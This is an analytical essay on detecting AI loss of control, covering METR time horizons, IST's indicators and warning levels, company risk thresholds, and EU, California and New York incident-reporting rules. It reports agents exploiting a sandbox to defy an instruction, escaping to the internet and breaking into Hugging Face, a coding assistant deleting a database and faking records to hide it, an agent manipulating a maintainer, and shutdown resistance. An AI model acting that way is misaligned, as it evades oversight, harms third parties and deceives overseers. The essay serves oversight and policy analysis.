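Suppose an agent does damage worth D an hour, and people take a hours to notice and another b hours to stop it. Then:

total damage = D × (a + b)

Greater autonomy tends to lengthen the time before anyone notices a problem, because nobody checks each step, while a loss of controllability lengthens the time needed to stop the system. Take an agent that does $1,000 of damage an hour. If somebody reviews its work every day and can halt it within an hour, the damage cannot exceed $25,000. If somebody reviews it only weekly and needs another week to halt it, the limit is $336,000. An engineer can estimate both delays before the agent has done anything wrong.

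People can also observe both properties while the harm is still small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July. An internal model was explicitly told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit a public request on the code-sharing site GitHub. A post in the wrong place does very little harm, but this one showed that the model could work alone for an hour and would use the time to get round an instruction.

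Autonomy and loss of controllability appear in very different disasters. An agent might empty bank accounts or shut down a port, but in both cases nobody approved each action or stopped the agent in time. A company that watches only for specific harms has to anticipate all of them.

Waiting for serious harm could also leave too little time to respond. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) warn in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that by the time incidents are widespread, the systems involved may already be in use at scale and acting faster than people can react. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

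The argument works best for harm that builds up over many steps. The agent at PocketOS erased a live database in nine seconds without resisting anyone, so neither a quicker review nor a better off switch would have helped. To prevent harm from a single irreversible command, engineers need to limit what the command can do.

### Measuring autonomy

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate. The usual rate is 50%. METR gives agents tasks that it has also timed people on, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

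chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, a law that takes 18 months to come into force will apply to agents with horizons about 32 times as long as those of the agents its drafters knew.

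An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours. It may also work much faster than a person, so the horizon does not mean that a company can leave it alone for 27 hours. If β is 1, the agent has a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes or less.

Customers care more about the 16 minutes. The longer figure may be more relevant to somebody worried about break-ins, because a failed attempt can have no consequences for the agent. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of getting past a barrier has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts.

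The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

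Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, for AI, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) itself warned in January that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved operating a computer by looking at its screen.

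Agents also do worse at real work than these figures suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that at an 80% success rate, the time horizons derived from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

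This is less reassuring about hacking than about office work. Agents are weakest at tasks where success is a matter of judgement, such as choosing a research direction. An agent can easily check whether a stolen password opens an account, so hacking is closer to the checkable tasks on which agents have improved fastest.

### Indicators and warning levels

A time horizon measures what an agent can do, so it is no guide to how the agent will behave. For behaviour, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), adapted a method that US intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. An indicator is a behaviour worth watching for, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

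- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, or working with other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what people have allowed.
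- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did.
- **Drift:** gradually losing alignment while in use.

Most of these are ways people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop a system. Autonomy is the reason to watch for them, because supervisors of an agent that acts without asking can only react to what it has already done. IST then sorts the evidence into six levels.

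| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different uses; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
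| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute as Level 2. IST was most worried by a case from the British tests, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. IST counted three indicators in this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation.

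IST's table lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4. IST may have meant the Level 4 conditions to apply together, and the British institute found no evidence of harm. But the table joins some conditions with semicolons and others with "and/or", so officials could cite the wording to place the same incident at either Level 2 or Level 4.

An earlier incident has the same problem. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret cases like this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. On that reading, the incident showed three indicators, as well as concealment and measurable harm, several months before IST published the scale. The researchers took no formal position on the level of risk at the time.

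### Red lines and company thresholds

In Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also proposed that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

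The other red lines depend on the last one, since nobody can enforce a limit that a system can secretly cross. But the statement included no tests for any of the red lines, and people could argue at length about when an increase in power becomes undue.

AI companies have written more detailed thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, has two that concern autonomy. One covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

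The other threshold covers automated research. A company's models meet it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, a year at double speed would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81, because it would contain two years' progress.

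In August, Anthropic concluded that it had not met this threshold, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Although both had extensive internal data, their disagreement is hard to settle because the threshold compares actual progress with what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

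Crossing a threshold does not necessarily halt development or deployment. At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic plans to publish an account of its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every developer also make a strong argument that its systems won't commit sabotage, but it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if others don't. At the research threshold, it plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development and at least one outside review. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, analysed an earlier version of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and described the same division between what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for everyone.

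OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also sets two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. At the "High" level, a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At the "Critical" level, it can improve AI without people, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research areas, with no threshold that would trigger a halt.

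Google DeepMind addressed controllability more directly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in September 2025 DeepMind extended its framework to misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, which the company added in 2026.

### What the law requires

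Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess loss of control as one of its four named risks. They must define measurable levels of risk and estimate when a future model will exceed the highest level their models have reached. They must also report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes a model copying its own weights out of the company.

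The AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death, serious damage or certain other harms. It therefore treats malfunctions and other incidents alike, but reporting usually starts only after harm has occurred.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury if the model uses it to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so Anthropic's blackmail experiments would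 not qualify. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York's legislature distinguished an AI's decision from a malfunction most clearly in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version required developers to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours if the incidents gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The bill listed the critical failure of technical or administrative controls separately, so a developer would have had to report a model's unrequested behavior even if every control had worked.

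Those words are not in the version that will take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act replaces the definition with one close to California's, keeps the 72-hour deadline and applies from 1 January 2027.

The first version of China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Chinese and Western officials thus recognise similar signs, but neither the framework nor the Beijing red lines require companies to report them.

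### False alarms

Autonomy is a poor warning sign because customers pay for it, so harmless agents have it too. If one in 1,000 highly autonomous agents would do serious harm given the chance, its autonomy wouldn't distinguish it from the other 999.

Continuing after an order to stop is more informative. Suppose the dangerous agent has an 80% chance of doing so in a test, and each of the others has a 1% chance because of bugs or unclear instructions. Then:

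chance that an agent that continues is dangerous = 0.8 / (0.8 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 7%

More than nine in ten alarms would be false. The resistance in Palisade's shutdown tests, for example, may have come from models that were confused about their instructions. But an agent that set off the alarm would be about 74 times as likely to be dangerous as one chosen at random. That would easily justify halting it for an inspection, though not banning it.

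Autonomy is still useful for deciding how much scrutiny an agent needs. Similarly, companies audit an accountant who can make payments alone more than one who needs a second signature. Treating every increase in an agent's time horizon as an emergency would be a serious mistake, because people would soon ignore the warnings.

### Ability without inclination

Thorstad's distinction between what an agent could do and what it will do applies to every capability threshold. A locksmith can break into most houses, but that doesn't mean he will. METR's chart measures what models can do, so it would look the same whether they were scrupulous or treacherous.

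Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's argument for safety can still be fairly simple when serious sabotage first becomes plausible, and can rely heavily on the limits of what the system can do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the model's inclinations. The threshold is therefore the point at which a developer should start making the argument, and reaching it doesn't mean that the model will misbehave. Testing a model's inclinations is much harder now that models can recognise tests.

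### Losses of control without a signal

Passive loss of control can happen without either sign. For example, a bank's staff might approve every loan that an AI system recommends, even though the system has little formal autonomy and would stop at once if told to. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect control to slip away gradually and discuss people surrendering it to AI. But all seven of their indicators describe the behaviour of AI systems, so none would detect the staff's habit of approving every recommendation.

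Organisations could instead measure how well their staff can still oversee the system. The bank could record how often staff overrule it, insert a few plainly bad recommendations to see who notices, and switch it off for a day to find out whether anyone can still assess a loan. A failed drill would be an early sign of lost controllability, even though the AI had done nothing wrong. Such drills wouldn't reveal the gradual loss of influence across a whole society that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because every bank might pass while the public still lost influence.

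Concealment is harder to deal with, because an agent capable enough to hide all its misconduct would produce the same clean record as a harmless one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, that those abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

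Defenders of early signs can answer that agents' first attempts at concealment will probably fail. In METR's catalogue of 44 incidents, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted its simulated sabotage when the project lead asked the right question. If abilities improve gradually, people will have some time to catch these failed attempts. But horizons that double every 3.6 months could make that time short, and a sudden jump in ability might remove it. Finding early signs is therefore more informative than finding none.

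### The signs before July 2026

OpenAI's agents showed several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. They had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and they gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June. The table applies each scheme, including those that did not bind OpenAI, to these two events.

| Scheme | Would the events have met it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
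| IST's levels | Level 1, or Level 2 if the two count as findings that converge on one indicator | None required |
| Beijing red lines | Arguably, if taking over a server unduly increased the agents' power | None required |
| Anthropic's sabotage threshold | Possibly, depending on how heavily OpenAI relied on the model | A published account of the risk |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No threshold for leaving a sandbox, only for the skills involved | None for the escape itself |
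| SB 53 | Probably not, as nobody was hurt and the agents are not known to have deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls | None |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Probably, if the takeover was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | A report within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act as amended | Probably not, for the same reasons as SB 53 | None |

The wording that New York dropped fits best. Under it, a report would have been due by 30 June, since OpenAI's responders learned of the agents' activity on 27 June. The agents first read confidential files at Hugging Face on 11 July, eleven days after that deadline. That would have been enough time for an official to ask why the tests were still running, although OpenAI's own staff had the same information and let the run continue.

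IST's scale is weakest in its treatment of controlled tests, the point that mattered most in July. It ranks an indication in a test below one in real use, which is sensible when the test can't affect anyone outside. OpenAI's tests could, so a Level 1 warning came from the same kind of run that later led to a break-in at another company. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Even the attack may not have been a critical safety incident under the law, because it injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe.

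All of these schemes take effect only after a model gains a certain ability or does something wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology found three conditions common to the incidents it reviewed: people had disabled some of the safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. These conditions also concern controllability, and the people running the tests could have checked them before starting the first agent.
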